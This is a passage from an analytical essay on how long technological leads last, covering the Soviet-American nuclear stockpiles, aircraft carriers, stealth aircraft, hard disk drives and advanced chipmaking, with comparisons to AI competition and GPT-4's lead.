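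The early start did not give the Soviet Union a lasting lead. It deployed only a handful of R-7s, which took hours to fuel and needed enormous launch sites. The first Atlas went on alert in October 1959, about the time the R-7 entered service. Satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviet Union had few missiles, although American politicians had been warning of a "missile gap" in its favour. By 1962 the United States had 213 ICBMs and 151 missiles on submarines, according to Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*. Norris and Cochran's totals imply that the Soviet Union had only about 105 warheads for its ICBMs and submarine missiles combined.

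The early missiles also lost their value quickly. The last Atlas squadrons became operational in late 1962, just as the first Minuteman went on alert. The Minuteman used solid fuel, and crews could launch it at short notice. By April 1965 the Air Force had taken every Atlas out of service.

### A short monopoly and a long lead in numbers

The American figures below are official counts. Those up to 1960 come from the Department of Energy, and those for 1962 come from the NNSA, the agency responsible for American warheads. The Soviet figures are estimates by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen in CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*.

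| Year | US warheads | Soviet warheads | Ratio | Year the US had reached the Soviet figure | Year the Soviet Union reached the US figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 299 | 5 | 60 | 1946 | 1956 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 | 12 | 1950 | 1961 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 1,605 | 12 | 1954 | 1975 |
| 1962 | 25,540 | 3,322 | 7.7 | 1956 | 1979 |

Between 1950 and 1962 the Soviet Union fell further behind the United States in time, even though the ratio of the American stockpile to the Soviet one fell from 60 to under 8. The backward-looking gap, the number of years since the American stockpile had been the size of the current Soviet one, grew from four to six. The forward-looking gap, the number of years the Soviet Union would take to reach the current American level, grew from six to seventeen. The Soviet Union overtook the United States only in 1978, when the American stockpile had been shrinking for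 most of a decade.

Almost none of this lead came from the American monopoly on the bomb. The United States had 170 bombs in 1949, less than 1% of its lead in 1962, and it retired 280 weapons in the next two years as better designs arrived. The rest of the lead came from faster building. From 1949 to 1962 the American stockpile grew by about 1,950 warheads a year and the Soviet one by about 255, a ratio of nearly eight to one. In the battleship race, Britain built only 1.4 times as fast as Germany, and its head start accounted for half its lead.

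Losing the monopoly was one reason the United States built bombs so fast. The Soviet Union had tried to keep its test secret to avoid giving the Americans a reason to speed up. In April 1950 the government report NSC 68 called for a huge increase in American military spending, partly in response to the Soviet bomb. According to Burr, the Soviet Union could have delivered very few bombs at the end of 1951 and started large-scale production only in 1953.

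### What the monopoly was worth

The United States gained little visible advantage from its four years as the only nuclear power. During that time the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe and, from June 1948 to May 1949, blockaded West Berlin. One reason is that the Americans had only 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. Another is that destroying cities was out of proportion to most disputes, so Soviet leaders could reasonably doubt that Truman would carry out a threat to do so.

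The monopoly may still have deterred something worse. It probably made it easier for the United States to promise in April 1949 to defend Western Europe, where Soviet troops far outnumbered Western ones. But nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would otherwise have attacked. CIA analysts at the time thought an attack unlikely, and Steury reports that later research has supported their view.

Korea is better evidence that the monopoly mattered. Burr argues that the Soviet bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950. If so, the American monopoly had been restraining him. But Evgueni Bajanov, whom Burr quotes, wrote that Stalin was more confident of "the Communist bloc's strength", and the bloc had also gained China in October 1949. The Soviet leadership rejected an invasion in late September 1949, almost four weeks after its bomb test, and Stalin agreed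 to one only early the next year. The bomb may have contributed to his decision, but it was not enough by itself.

Once both sides had the bomb, a lead in numbers became hard to use. Norris thinks that the Soviet Union matched every American technical advance and that the United States could never exploit its superiority. The political scientist James Fearon argues more generally, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), that even a state with overwhelming economic and conventional military advantages cannot safely invade a rival with nuclear weapons. A follower needs only enough warheads to strike back after an attack. The stock-and-rate model doesn't capture this, because it assigns the same value to the thousandth warhead as to the first.

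### Do AI ideas spread faster than nuclear ones?

Captain Kyle Dotterrer of the US Army argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that AI breakthroughs cannot give a country the kind of lead that earlier military technologies did. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for nearly a century, he writes, yet only nine countries have built a nuclear weapon, because governments can deny others enriched uranium and precision equipment. He notes that the chips AI needs are sold around the world, and that AI ideas circulate openly through published papers, released models and researchers who change jobs. He counts nearly 45,000 AI papers posted to open servers in 2025, up from about 12,500 in 2021. He says rivals can now copy a breakthrough in months or weeks, when they once needed years or decades.

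The nuclear record supports him on speed. Even with stolen designs and unlimited state backing, the Soviet Union needed 49 months after the first American test to test its own bomb, whereas Epoch AI found an average lag of three months for open-weight models. But the number of nuclear states is a poor measure of a leader's advantage over its strongest rival. The United States had a much shorter lead over the Soviet Union than over everyone else. Britain needed seven years, France fourteen and a half, and China nineteen. Some countries that could have built a bomb chose not to, and others lacked adoption capacity, the money and organisation to use an innovation after learning of it.

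His claim about rare materials is weaker, because that belief misled the CIA. A declassified 1949 estimate, held by the National Security Archive, put the total yield of the mines the Soviet Union was then working at about 2,500 tons of uranium metal by 1957. In 1954 the CIA estimated that just part of the Soviet supply had produced 10,000 to 15,000 tons by the end of 1953. Scarce uranium held the Soviet Union back for less time than the analysts expected, though it probably did limit how many bombs followed the first. A shortage of advanced chips could likewise delay a rich rival's first strong model a little and its large-scale use much more. Dotterrer similarly argues that when everyone has the ideas, the advantage goes to whoever has the computing power and skilled people to apply them fastest.

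The American government published a good deal about its bomb project in 1945, and spies stole much of the rest. The leading American AI companies now publish little about how they train their strongest models. The bigger difference between the two cases is that rivals can use a released AI model and learn from its answers, but nobody could buy an American bomb to take apart.

Nuclear programmes are also easier to see than AI programmes. In the same collection as Fearon's chapter, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe note that nuclear technology has visible facilities and a narrow range of uses, while civilian and military AI are often the same thing. In September 1949, filters on an American weather aircraft picked up debris from the Soviet test within days of the explosion, and before the month ended Truman knew that the American monopoly was over. A laboratory that trained a stronger model and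 kept it private would leave no comparable trace, so a leader in AI could lose its lead without finding out.

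## Aircraft carriers and stealth aircraft: jumps that few rivals could copy

Germany answered HMS *Dreadnought* in 34 months, and the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States did. Aircraft carriers and stealth aircraft spread much more slowly. Most navies have never learned to fight with large carriers, and China put its first stealth fighter into service 34 years after the first American stealth aircraft. The United States built the first stealth aircraft and kept its lead, whereas Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier and fell behind the United States and Japan.

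### How Britain lost its lead in carriers

An aircraft carrier is a warship with a flat deck for launching and landing aircraft. HMS *Argus*, which joined the Royal Navy in September 1918, was the first with a clear deck along its whole length. The United States and Japan each had a carrier by the end of 1922, so rivals matched the ship in about four years. Britain still led at that point. In September 1939 it had seven carriers to Japan's six and America's five, although only one, HMS *Ark Royal*, was modern. By the end of 1941, the Japanese and American navies were better than the British at using their carriers.

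The political scientist Michael Horowitz blames the Royal Navy's attachment to the battleship. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he writes that British admirals at first valued carriers almost entirely as bases for aircraft that spotted for battleships. The United States and Japan had less at stake in the battleship and saw that carriers could strike on their own.

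This explains only part of the difference. A 1922 treaty gave Britain and the United States equal battleship tonnage, so American admirals had about as much to lose. But the Americans had a better way of testing new ideas. Many future admirals studied or taught at the Naval War College, where officers tried out tactics in war games, while a posting to a British staff college did little for an officer's career. British officers had also grasped the carrier's striking power by November 1940, when 21 biplanes from HMS *Illustrious* put three Italian battleships out of action at Taranto, 13 months before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

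Control of the aircraft probably mattered more. In April 1918 the British government merged the navy's air service into the new Royal Air Force, and the Admiralty did not regain full control of its aircraft until May 1939. In between, the navy owned the carriers while a service with different priorities was in charge of their aircraft, and few officers with flying experience rose to senior naval posts. The American navy set up a Bureau of Aeronautics in 1921, and a 1926 law reserved command of carriers for aviators. Japan's navy also kept its own aircraft, and a British mission trained its airmen in 1921 and 1922.

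Industrial scale then decided who led among the navies that had learned to use carriers. Japan sent six carriers to Pearl Harbor and lost four of them at Midway in June 1942. The United States commissioned 17 large *Essex*-class carriers before Japan surrendered, whereas Britain completed six fleet carriers during the war. Even the US Navy did not fully put its interwar ideas into practice until 1943, when it formed fast carrier task forces. Carriers and their aircraft cost so much that it had had few chances to practise in peacetime. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* argues that successful navies throughout history have stood out by mastering new tools, not just inventing them.

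According to Hone and Friedman's *The Development of the Angled-Deck Aircraft Carrier*, three British innovations after the war made the modern carrier possible: the steam catapult, an optical landing aid and the angled deck, which lets a pilot who misses the landing fly off again. The United States Navy quickly adopted all three.

### Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity

Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. The money is chiefly the cost per unit, which matters more when the technology has no civilian market to share the expense. The organisational change covers recruitment, training and doctrine. A state's *adoption capacity* is its ability to meet both requirements.

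According to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*, Horowitz uses three indicators of whether a force can reorganise. A force adapts more easily if it defines its task broadly, spends more on experiments and is young. He measures a force's age by the time since the country last changed regime or lost a major war.

Horowitz draws two main predictions from the theory. Expensive innovations favour states that are already rich and powerful, while cheap ones threaten them. Innovations that demand a lot of reorganisation give first movers a longer advantage. His four cases differ in both cost and the reorganisation they demand, and the predictions lead to these expectations.

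| Innovation | Cost | Organisational change | Who should gain | First mover's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier warfare | High | High | Rich states that can reorganise | Long |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | Rich states | Short |
| Dreadnought-type battleships | Medium | Medium | Between the extremes | Medium |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Young, flexible groups | Long |

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, while the United States has led in carriers for more than 80, as the theory would suggest. But the advantage goes to the first state to master an innovation, which may not be the state that invented it. Horowitz, in *The diffusion of military power*, the dissertation behind the book, warns that large organisational changes can handicap the wealthiest states and shift power towards smaller, more nimble ones. A jump that requires such changes can therefore remove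 an old leader and then protect the new one for a long time.

On this theory, late movers often do better not to copy. They can give up on the capability, ally with the leader or look for a way to defeat it. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, quotes Horowitz's conclusion that most countries prefer submarines and anti-ship missiles to carriers of their own. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed. Horowitz wrote in 2018 that China had worked on it for two decades and was only beginning to become competent. Carrier warfare takes years of practice because the ship, its aircraft and the rest of the fleet have to work together.

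The Yale reviewer complains that Horowitz never properly defines organisational capital, so it is easy to infer from a state's success that it had enough. His age indicator doesn't explain why the American navy did better than the British one, since neither country had changed regime or lost a major war for over a century. The reviewer also thinks Horowitz sets too high a standard for adopting carriers, and would count France's *Charles de Gaulle* as a success. A lower standard lengthens the list of adopters, but only slightly for the most demanding type, carriers that launch aircraft by catapult. Besides the United States, only France and, since November 2025, China have one, and the French catapults are American.

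### How stealth worked, and what it devalued

Stealth aircraft reflect so little energy back to a radar that air defences detect them very late or not at all. The distance at which a radar can detect an aircraft rises with the fourth root of the aircraft's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects. Halving the distance therefore requires a cross-section 16 times smaller. *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (Westwick, 2021) reports that in 1974 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and the US Air Force set out to cut the distance by a factor of ten, which meant a cross-section 10,000 times smaller. Most of the reduction came from the aircraft's shape rather than from radar-absorbing materials.

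Lockheed's F-117, the first operational stealth aircraft, first flew in 1981 and entered service in 1983, but the US government kept it secret until November 1988. In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq had strong radar-based defences but shot down no stealth aircraft. A mission that had once needed dozens of aircraft now needed one. Stealth therefore devalued rivals' radars and missiles more than the leader's own aircraft, whereas *Dreadnought* had devalued every navy's battleships, including Britain's.

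The Soviet Union had the central idea behind stealth aircraft. Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at a Soviet military radar institute, had published a theory that filled gaps in the existing account of how objects scatter radar waves. The US Air Force translated it, and American designers, especially at Northrop, used it in their calculations. Soviet officials knew about the American project by 1975 from the American trade press.

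Turning the idea into an aircraft was harder. Lockheed and Northrop could draw on two decades of radar research, government work on computerised flight controls, and machinists who could build to extreme tolerances. Three loose screw heads protruding less than an eighth of an inch could spoil the stealth effect. Westwick's history also gives an American example of an old skill getting in the way. Lockheed engineers, including Kelly Johnson, the founder of its advanced design division, insisted that aerodynamics should come first, but the company put radar specialists in charge. Northrop gave its aerodynamicists more say and lost the contest that led to the F-117. Its experience with curved shapes then helped it win the B-2 bomber contract in 1981. Because the government had paid for two rival teams, the country kept its lead despite Northrop's bad choice.

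China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in the autumn of 2017, 34 years after the American F-117. That gap overstates the difficulty of copying the F-117, because the Soviet Union, the most likely imitator, collapsed in 1991 and China began work only in the late 1990s. The American F-22, which entered service in 2005, is a closer match for the J-20 and preceded it by 12 years.

### Why espionage was not enough

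Many scholars assume that followers have an advantage because they can copy the leader's successes and avoid its mistakes. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that this is true only if the follower can acquire the necessary laboratories, factories and skilled workers fairly easily, and if the leader's know-how spreads quickly. They argue that the growing complexity of weapons has undermined both conditions.

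A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The number of possible conflicts between components grows much faster. If any two can conflict, 300 components have about 45,000 possible conflicts and 300,000 have about 45 billion. Software adds more possible conflicts, and it has grown from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 1.7 million in the F-22.

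Complexity has also separated military industry from civilian industry. During the First World War, Rolls-Royce, then a car maker, was delivering excellent aircraft engines within a year of starting to make them. Modern weapons need tools that ordinary factories lack. A spy ring gave the Soviet Union information about how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to make them. The Gillis use this example to show the limits of espionage, though the Soviet Union solved the problem in the early 1980s by buying suitable machines from Toshiba Machine of Japan, in breach of Western export controls.

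Much of the remaining know-how is tacit: people gain it from experience and cannot fully write it down. The Gillis, writing in War on the Rocks, quote the former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors as saying that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". This knowledge is also spread among many people. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, a much later stealth fighter, so a single defector could reveal little. Even the original maker can lose such knowledge. When the United States needed more Fogbank, a secret material used in its nuclear warheads, few records survived and most of the experts had left. Making it again took ten years and more than $90 million.

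China is a demanding test of the theory that stealth aircraft are hard to copy, because it had so much help. Hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs for stealth fighters, and China obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia in 1999. Russia, Israel and Western companies supplied technology and training. Yet the J-20 took about 20 years from launch to service, as long as the F-22 had, and its shape was less stealthy from the sides and rear. China spent about $22 billion on military jet engines between 2010 and 2015, but three of the four J-20s that performed at its main air show in 2018 had Russian engines.

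Copying did not save much money either, according to the Gillis. They cite estimates of $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, and put the saving at 14 to 20%, but those prices imply 16 to 30%. The price per aircraft is also weak evidence of research costs, where a copier should save most.

The weakest part of the Gillis' argument is the comparison with Germany, which they say copied *Dreadnought* in three to five years. They attribute the difference between the two cases to complexity. But Germany already made better armour plate than Britain in 1906, while China in the 1990s had experience only with Soviet aircraft designs from the 1950s and 1960s. A follower that starts further behind will take longer whatever it is copying. The evidence on the J-20's electronics is also indirect. The Gillis had little information about its radar and data systems, so they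 inferred problems there from reported trouble with its flight controls.

### Replies, and what China has built since

The debate was partly about why these weapons spread slowly. The Gillis list Horowitz among the scholars who think hardware is easy to copy, because his theory puts the main difficulty in using a weapon well, whereas they put it in making one. The two sides are close on stealth, since Horowitz had written that few countries could imitate a costly, complex technology with only military uses. *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019) continued the exchange in the journal that had published the Gillis' article. An earlier exchange, which includes *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (Gilli and Gilli, 2015), was about whether adoption capacity explains the spread of suicide bombing.

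Other analysts disagreed about how long the American lead would last. The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US* (2019) took the Gillis' work to mean that the first mover's advantage may be growing. The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) warned that China, unlike the Soviet Union, might match American military technology, because its technical abilities were growing as fast as its economy. In 2014, *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony to the congressional U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, had already said that applied research was holding China back but manufacturing no longer was. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Here Comes Adversary Stealth* noted that foreign stealth fighters had appeared sooner than American intelligence expected, though some might fall short of true stealth for years.

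China has since removed some of the weaknesses that the Gillis described. J-20s flew with Chinese engines at the 2021 air show. By 2025, outside estimates put the J-20 fleet at well over 200, more than the number of F-22s ever built, although the United States and its allies had received more than 1,000 F-35s. China showed a second stealth fighter, the J-35A, in November 2024. A year later it commissioned the carrier *Fujian*, which uses electromagnetic catapults to launch a naval version of that aircraft.

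This progress fits the Gillis' narrower claim, that a rising power cannot catch up at a fraction of the leader's cost and time. It fits less well with their expectation that American superiority would last. Although the 12-year gap between the F-22 and the J-20 is long for an arms race, it is short for a great power's planning. The United States also let part of its advantage lapse by ending F-22 production in 2011. Six years later, the Air Force estimated that restarting production would cost $10 billion.

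### The conditions that protected the leader

Tacit knowledge protects a leader most when the product has to work reliably for years, because a rival who steals the drawings still has to find most of the faults by testing. Soviet spies obtained a bomb design that worked the first time, but a bomb needs to work only once, while a fighter has to fly for thousands of hours with engines that almost never fail. *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) says that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is too high for the single-engine F-35.

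A supporting industry protects the leader only while rivals can neither make equivalent products nor buy them from a third country. Soviet purchases from Toshiba Machine closed one gap that spying had left, and Russian engines kept the J-20 programme going while Chinese engines were unreliable. The protection therefore depends on whether suppliers' governments prevent such sales, as well as on how hard the products are to make.

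Organisational change protects whoever completes it first, but it is also the condition most likely to hurt an established leader. Britain had the ships, yards and inventions it needed for carrier warfare but divided control of them between two services. The American stealth programme avoided a similar failure because its managers were willing to overrule the country's most respected aircraft designers.

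AI has some of these protections and lacks others. Horowitz expects software to spread faster than hardware, and technologies with commercial uses to spread faster than purely military ones. AI differs from stealth on both counts, though he adds that the cost of computing power could still keep followers out. The Gillis think military AI will be hard to copy because armies must build it into complex weapons and learn through trial and error. Their argument applies better to an AI system inside a fighter aircraft than to a model that a rival can query over the internet.

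## Disk drives and advanced chips: how firms fared when the technology changed

Cost and organisation determined which countries could copy carriers and stealth aircraft, and they also explain why the hard disk drive and advanced chip industries developed so differently. Newcomers repeatedly overtook the leading disk drive firms, while each generation of advanced chips left fewer firms able to compete, although first place still changed hands.

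Hard disk drives store a computer's data on spinning magnetic disks, which shrank from 14 inches across in the 1970s to 1.8 inches in 1992. In *The Innovator's Dilemma*, Christensen (1997) recorded the specifications of every drive companies introduced from 1975 to 1994 and noted which firms adopted each new technology first. His data contradicted his expectation that leading firms failed because they could not keep up with the pace of change.

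### The improvements that established firms led

Established disk-drive firms were the first to adopt every change that gave their existing customers more of what they already wanted. Christensen calls these changes *sustaining*. Some were very hard. IBM and its rivals each spent more than $100 million switching the read-write head, the part that passes over the disk, from an older magnetic material to thin metal films. Of the about sixty firms that entered the industry between 1982 and 1986, only four tried thin-film heads in their first products, and all four failed.

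Christensen reports the same pattern whether a sustaining change built on a firm's skills or made them obsolete. Tushman and Anderson had expected changes that made old skills obsolete to bring in new firms, but in disk drives the preferences of existing customers mattered more.

### How the smaller drives won

Christensen calls a technology *disruptive* if it is worse by the standards of existing customers but appeals to new ones. In 1981 a typical 5.25-inch drive held 10 megabytes and an 8-inch drive held 60. The smaller drive was five times slower and cost four times as much per megabyte. But it weighed 6 pounds instead of 21 and cost $2,000 instead of $3,000, so it suited the new desktop computers.

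| Size | Early makers | First main use | What established makers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-inch, 1978 | Shugart Associates, Micropolis, Priam, Quantum | Minicomputers | Two thirds of 14-inch makers never offered one |
| 5.25-inch, 1980 | Seagate, Miniscribe | Desktop computers | Half of 8-inch makers had one by 1985 |
| 3.5-inch, 1984 | Rodime, then Conner Peripherals | Portable computers | 35% of 5.25-inch makers had one by 1988 |
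| 2.5-inch, 1989 | Prairietek | Notebook computers | Conner took 95% of the market within a year |
| 1.8-inch, 1992 | New firms | Portable heart monitors | New firms held 98% of the market in 1995 |

The smaller drives then improved faster than customers' needs grew. When the 5.25-inch drive appeared, minicomputer makers wanted at least 40 megabytes, four times what it could hold. Its capacity grew by about 50% a year, while the minicomputer makers' requirements grew by about 25%. At those rates, the small drive would catch up in about eight years. Its makers could then sell to the older firms' customers too.

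The established firms were able to build the new drives. Their 8-inch models came about two years late but performed as well as the newcomers'. Seagate, a newcomer in 1980, is an example of how the delay happened. In early 1985 its engineers showed customers a working 3.5-inch prototype. Makers of desktop computers wanted 40 to 60 megabytes, and the prototype offered 20 at a higher cost per megabyte, so Seagate's executives cancelled it. Conner sold its small drives to Compaq, which had invested $30 million in the company, and had $113 million in revenue in its first year of shipping. Seagate did not ship a 3.5-inch drive until early 1988.

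Seagate survived the mistake and bought Conner in 1996, but 109 of the 129 firms that entered the industry after 1976 failed. Christensen also writes that every maker of 14-inch drives eventually left the industry. This cannot include IBM, which still made drives in 1995, so he may mean only the firms that sold drives to other computer makers.

The 2.5-inch drive only partly fits Christensen's explanation. He says established firms kept this market because the laptop makers who had bought their 3.5-inch drives now wanted smaller ones, which made the new drive a sustaining change for them. That is true of Conner, but Seagate had sold almost none of its 3.5-inch drives to makers of portable computers, and it still introduced a 2.5-inch model within about two years of Prairietek. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* reports that researchers have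 seldom tested the wider theory and that the published tests do not confirm it.

### Did experience help or hurt?

King and Tucci, in *Incumbent Entry into New Market Niches* (2002), studied 174 organisations from 1976 to 1995, nearly all the firms in the industry rather than a few prominent ones. For each year they estimated the chance that a firm would start making the next size of drive, given its past sales, market share, nationality and other characteristics.

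Firms with more sales experience were more likely to enter new markets, contrary to what we would expect if selling to old customers blinded managers to those markets. A firm one standard deviation above the average in experience had about 1.9 times the odds of entering in a given year, other things being equal. Eight of the ten largest makers in 1995 had started with an earlier size of drive, five of them with the 14-inch.

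Experience also made entry more valuable. King and Tucci estimated what firms would have sold if they had made the opposite choice about entering the 5.25-inch drive market. Those that entered sold about 87,000 units on average and would have sold about 6,000 if they had stayed out. Those that stayed out sold about 3,000 and would have sold 18,000 if they had entered. The second comparison does not include the cost of entering or the lower prices that more competition would have brought, so staying out may still have been sensible for some firms.

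These results conflict with Christensen's less than they seem to. King and Tucci counted a firm as entering the 8-inch market if it did so at any time up to 1987, nine years after the first such drive, so a firm could be a successful entrant in their data and a late one in his. They also say that their methods cannot explain who became the market leader, and they allow that experience might hold back the very largest firms. So experience helped firms stay in the industry but may not have helped them stay in first place.

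### How much of the delay was self-interest?

An established firm might also delay because a new drive would take sales from its old one, the effect that Arrow described. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, compared the size of this effect with two others. One is the established firm's incentive to adopt early and discourage rivals from entering. The other is the difference between its costs of adopting the new drive and a newcomer's, which may be higher or lower.

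Igami (2013), a draft of the same paper, covers the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998. Igami chose these sizes because both went into desktop computers and competed directly. From prices and sales, he estimated how readily buyers switched between them. He then worked out production costs and used them to calculate the profit a firm would earn with any given number of rivals.

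Igami then modeled the industry as a game in which, each year, every firm that made only the old drive chose to leave, carry on or add the new one, and every potential newcomer chose whether to enter. He estimated the one-off costs of adopting the new drive by finding the values that made the firms' actual choices most likely. He could then rerun the industry's history with one motive removed at a time. He measured the delay as the difference between the share of newcomers and the share of established firms that had adopted the new drive, averaged over the early years.

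| Version of history in the 2013 draft | Delay, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| As estimated | 10.3 |
| Established firms ignore the sales they would take from their own old drives | 5.3 |
| No firm tries to discourage rivals | 16.5 |
| Established firms and newcomers pay the same cost | 51.7 |

In the draft, reluctance to compete with their own products accounts for about half of established firms' delay. The published paper raises the estimate to at least 57%. Established firms also had reasons to move sooner. They wanted to discourage rivals, and their one-off cost was 1.99 on the model's scale, compared with 4.60 for newcomers.

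The cost comparison is less clear than it looks because a newcomer paid to enter the industry as well as to adopt the new drive. It could recover about 4.00 by leaving. Subtracting that leaves only 0.60 for the innovation itself, so newcomers may have been better at innovating and at a disadvantage only in other respects.

Igami also assumes that firms correctly foresaw how demand would grow, which rules out Seagate's error about portable computers. If managers misjudged the market, the error would appear in his results as a higher cost for established firms. Christensen had argued that a new drive sells first to new customers, and takes sales from the old one only if the established firm waits until newcomers attack its home market. Igami studied only desktop computers, which left out the market where this argument is strongest. His figure is good evidence that self-interest mattered, but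 it does not show that customers' advice was unimportant.

New drive sizes eventually stopped changing the firms' ranking. The 3.5-inch drive remained the standard for desktop computers, and the industry shrank from a dozen global makers to three between 1995 and 2015, according to Igami and Uetake (2016).

### Fewer chipmakers in every generation

The manufacture of advanced logic chips, the processors that do a computer's calculations, became similarly concentrated over roughly the same years, and new technology drove the change. Each generation of chips packs in more transistors, which are tiny switches. Manufacturers name the generations in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre), although the names no longer match any real dimension. Counts of the firms making older generations vary by a few, depending on who counts as a manufacturer.

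| Generation | First volume production | Firms making logic chips |
|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 2001 | About 25 |
| 90 nm | 2003–04 | About 18 |
| 65 nm | 2005–06 | About 14 |
| 45/40 nm | 2007–08 | About 12 |
| 32/28 nm | 2010–11 | About 9 |
| 16/14 nm | 2014–15 | 4 at first: Intel, Samsung, TSMC, GlobalFoundries |
| 7 nm (Intel's 10 nm) | 2018–19 | 3 at first: TSMC, Samsung, Intel |
| 5 nm (Intel's "Intel 4") | 2020 | 2 at first: TSMC, Samsung; Intel followed in 2023 |

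Rising costs pushed firms out of making advanced chips. Intel's first large factory for 45 nm chips, which opened in 2007, cost $3 billion. In 2011 Intel announced one for 14 nm at more than $5 billion. The factory that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, began in 2018 for 5 nm chips cost about $17 billion, partly because it was much bigger. From 5 nm onwards, manufacturers also needed machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and each costs well over $100 million.

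A factory this expensive pays only if it runs nearly full, so a firm needs enormous sales as well as the money to build it. Texas Instruments decided in 2007 to stop developing its own advanced processes after 45 nm. AMD, Intel's main rival in computer processors, spun off its factories in 2009 as GlobalFoundries. In 2014 IBM agreed to pay GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its chip-making business. GlobalFoundries gave up on 7 nm in 2018. But China's SMIC reached 7 nm by 2022 without EUV machines, which export controls keep it from buying.

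### How Intel lost first place to TSMC

Intel led the chip industry for decades, and in 2012 its lead was unusually large. It had just begun selling chips with fin-shaped transistors, which leak less current than flat ones. TSMC did not make such chips in volume until 2015.

| Comparable generations | Intel | TSMC | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fin-shaped transistors | 2012 | 2015 | Intel, by three years |
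| Intel 10 nm, TSMC 7 nm | 2019 | 2018 | TSMC, by about a year |
| Intel 4, TSMC 5 nm | 2023 | 2020 | TSMC, by about three years |

Intel's first mistake was turning down Apple, which asked it to make the iPhone's processor before the phone came out in 2007. Paul Otellini, then Intel's chief executive, later explained that Apple's price was below Intel's forecast of the cost, that the forecast was wrong, and that sales were a hundred times what anyone had expected. The decision resembles Seagate's about the 3.5-inch drive, since each phone chip earned much less than the processors Intel sold for personal computers.

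TSMC was better placed to serve the new market because it had made chips designed by other companies since 1987 and could combine orders from many of them in one factory. When its founder, Morris Chang, returned as chief executive in 2009, he more than doubled annual investment within a year, to about $6 billion. In 2014 TSMC began making iPhone processors. Apple bought huge numbers of chips from the newest process every year, which paid for the next factory and gave TSMC's engineers practice.

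Intel's 14 nm chips arrived late, in 2014, and it then tried to do too much in one step. For 10 nm it aimed to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area, when doubling was normal, without EUV machines, which weren't ready. Engineers had to print the finest layers in several passes, and too many of the chips came out faulty. Intel postponed large-scale production from 2016 to 2017 and eventually to 2019. TSMC moved in smaller steps. It introduced a 10 nm process in 2017, a 7 nm process without EUV in 2018, a 7 nm version that used EUV for a few layers in 2019, and a 5 nm process that used EUV more heavily in 2020.

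Intel committed about $4 billion to ASML in 2012, partly to speed up the development of EUV, but its first EUV chips did not reach the market until 2023. In July 2020 it admitted that its next process was a year behind schedule. That November, Apple began replacing the Intel processors in its Macs with its own designs, made by TSMC. By 2024 Intel was paying TSMC to make the main parts of some of its own processors. Intel and TSMC began volume production of their next generations of chips at about the same time, at the end of 2025, so Intel may have closed much of the gap in timing. But it had not won back the customers it had lost, and TSMC still made most of the world's leading AI chips.

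### The price of a place in the race

Newcomers could afford some of the jumps in disk drive technology. The 8-inch drive used standard parts, and $30 million from Compaq was enough to help start Conner. Thin-film heads cost several times as much to develop, and established firms came out ahead. A jump that opens a cheap new path therefore helps newcomers, especially when the leaders' customers don't yet want the product, while one that raises the cost of staying in the industry helps the richest firms.

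Money did not decide which rich firm led. In 2016 Intel's revenue was about twice TSMC's, and from 2012 to 2017 each invested about $10 billion a year in factories and equipment. Intel could easily afford to compete, but it lost its lead because of a technical gamble and a missed market. Samsung, which also had ample money, began making 3 nm chips in June 2022, six months before TSMC, but too many were faulty and the large customers stayed with TSMC.

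The rising cost of factories also helped newcomers in chip design. Once TSMC would make anyone's chips, Nvidia and Apple could compete with Intel without building a factory. AMD gained most directly. It had given up its factories partly because it could not afford them, and in 2019 it sold 7 nm desktop processors made by TSMC while Intel was still selling 14 nm ones.

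## GPT-4, 2023 to 2024: a lead of one year

In 2022 Google's position in AI resembled Intel's position in chips ten years earlier. Google had more AI chips, data and researchers than any rival, and it had invented the design its rivals used. OpenAI had a few hundred people and rented its computers from Microsoft. On March 14, 2023, it released GPT-4, a large language model, which is a program that learns to predict text and can then answer questions and write text and code. No other developer matched GPT-4 for almost a year.

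### Why Google's advantages did not protect it

In 2017 eight Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the Transformer and made its design available to everyone. This type of neural network handles all the words of a passage at once instead of one after another, so developers can spread its training over many chips. Nearly every large language model since has used it, including OpenAI's GPT models, where the T stands for "transformer".

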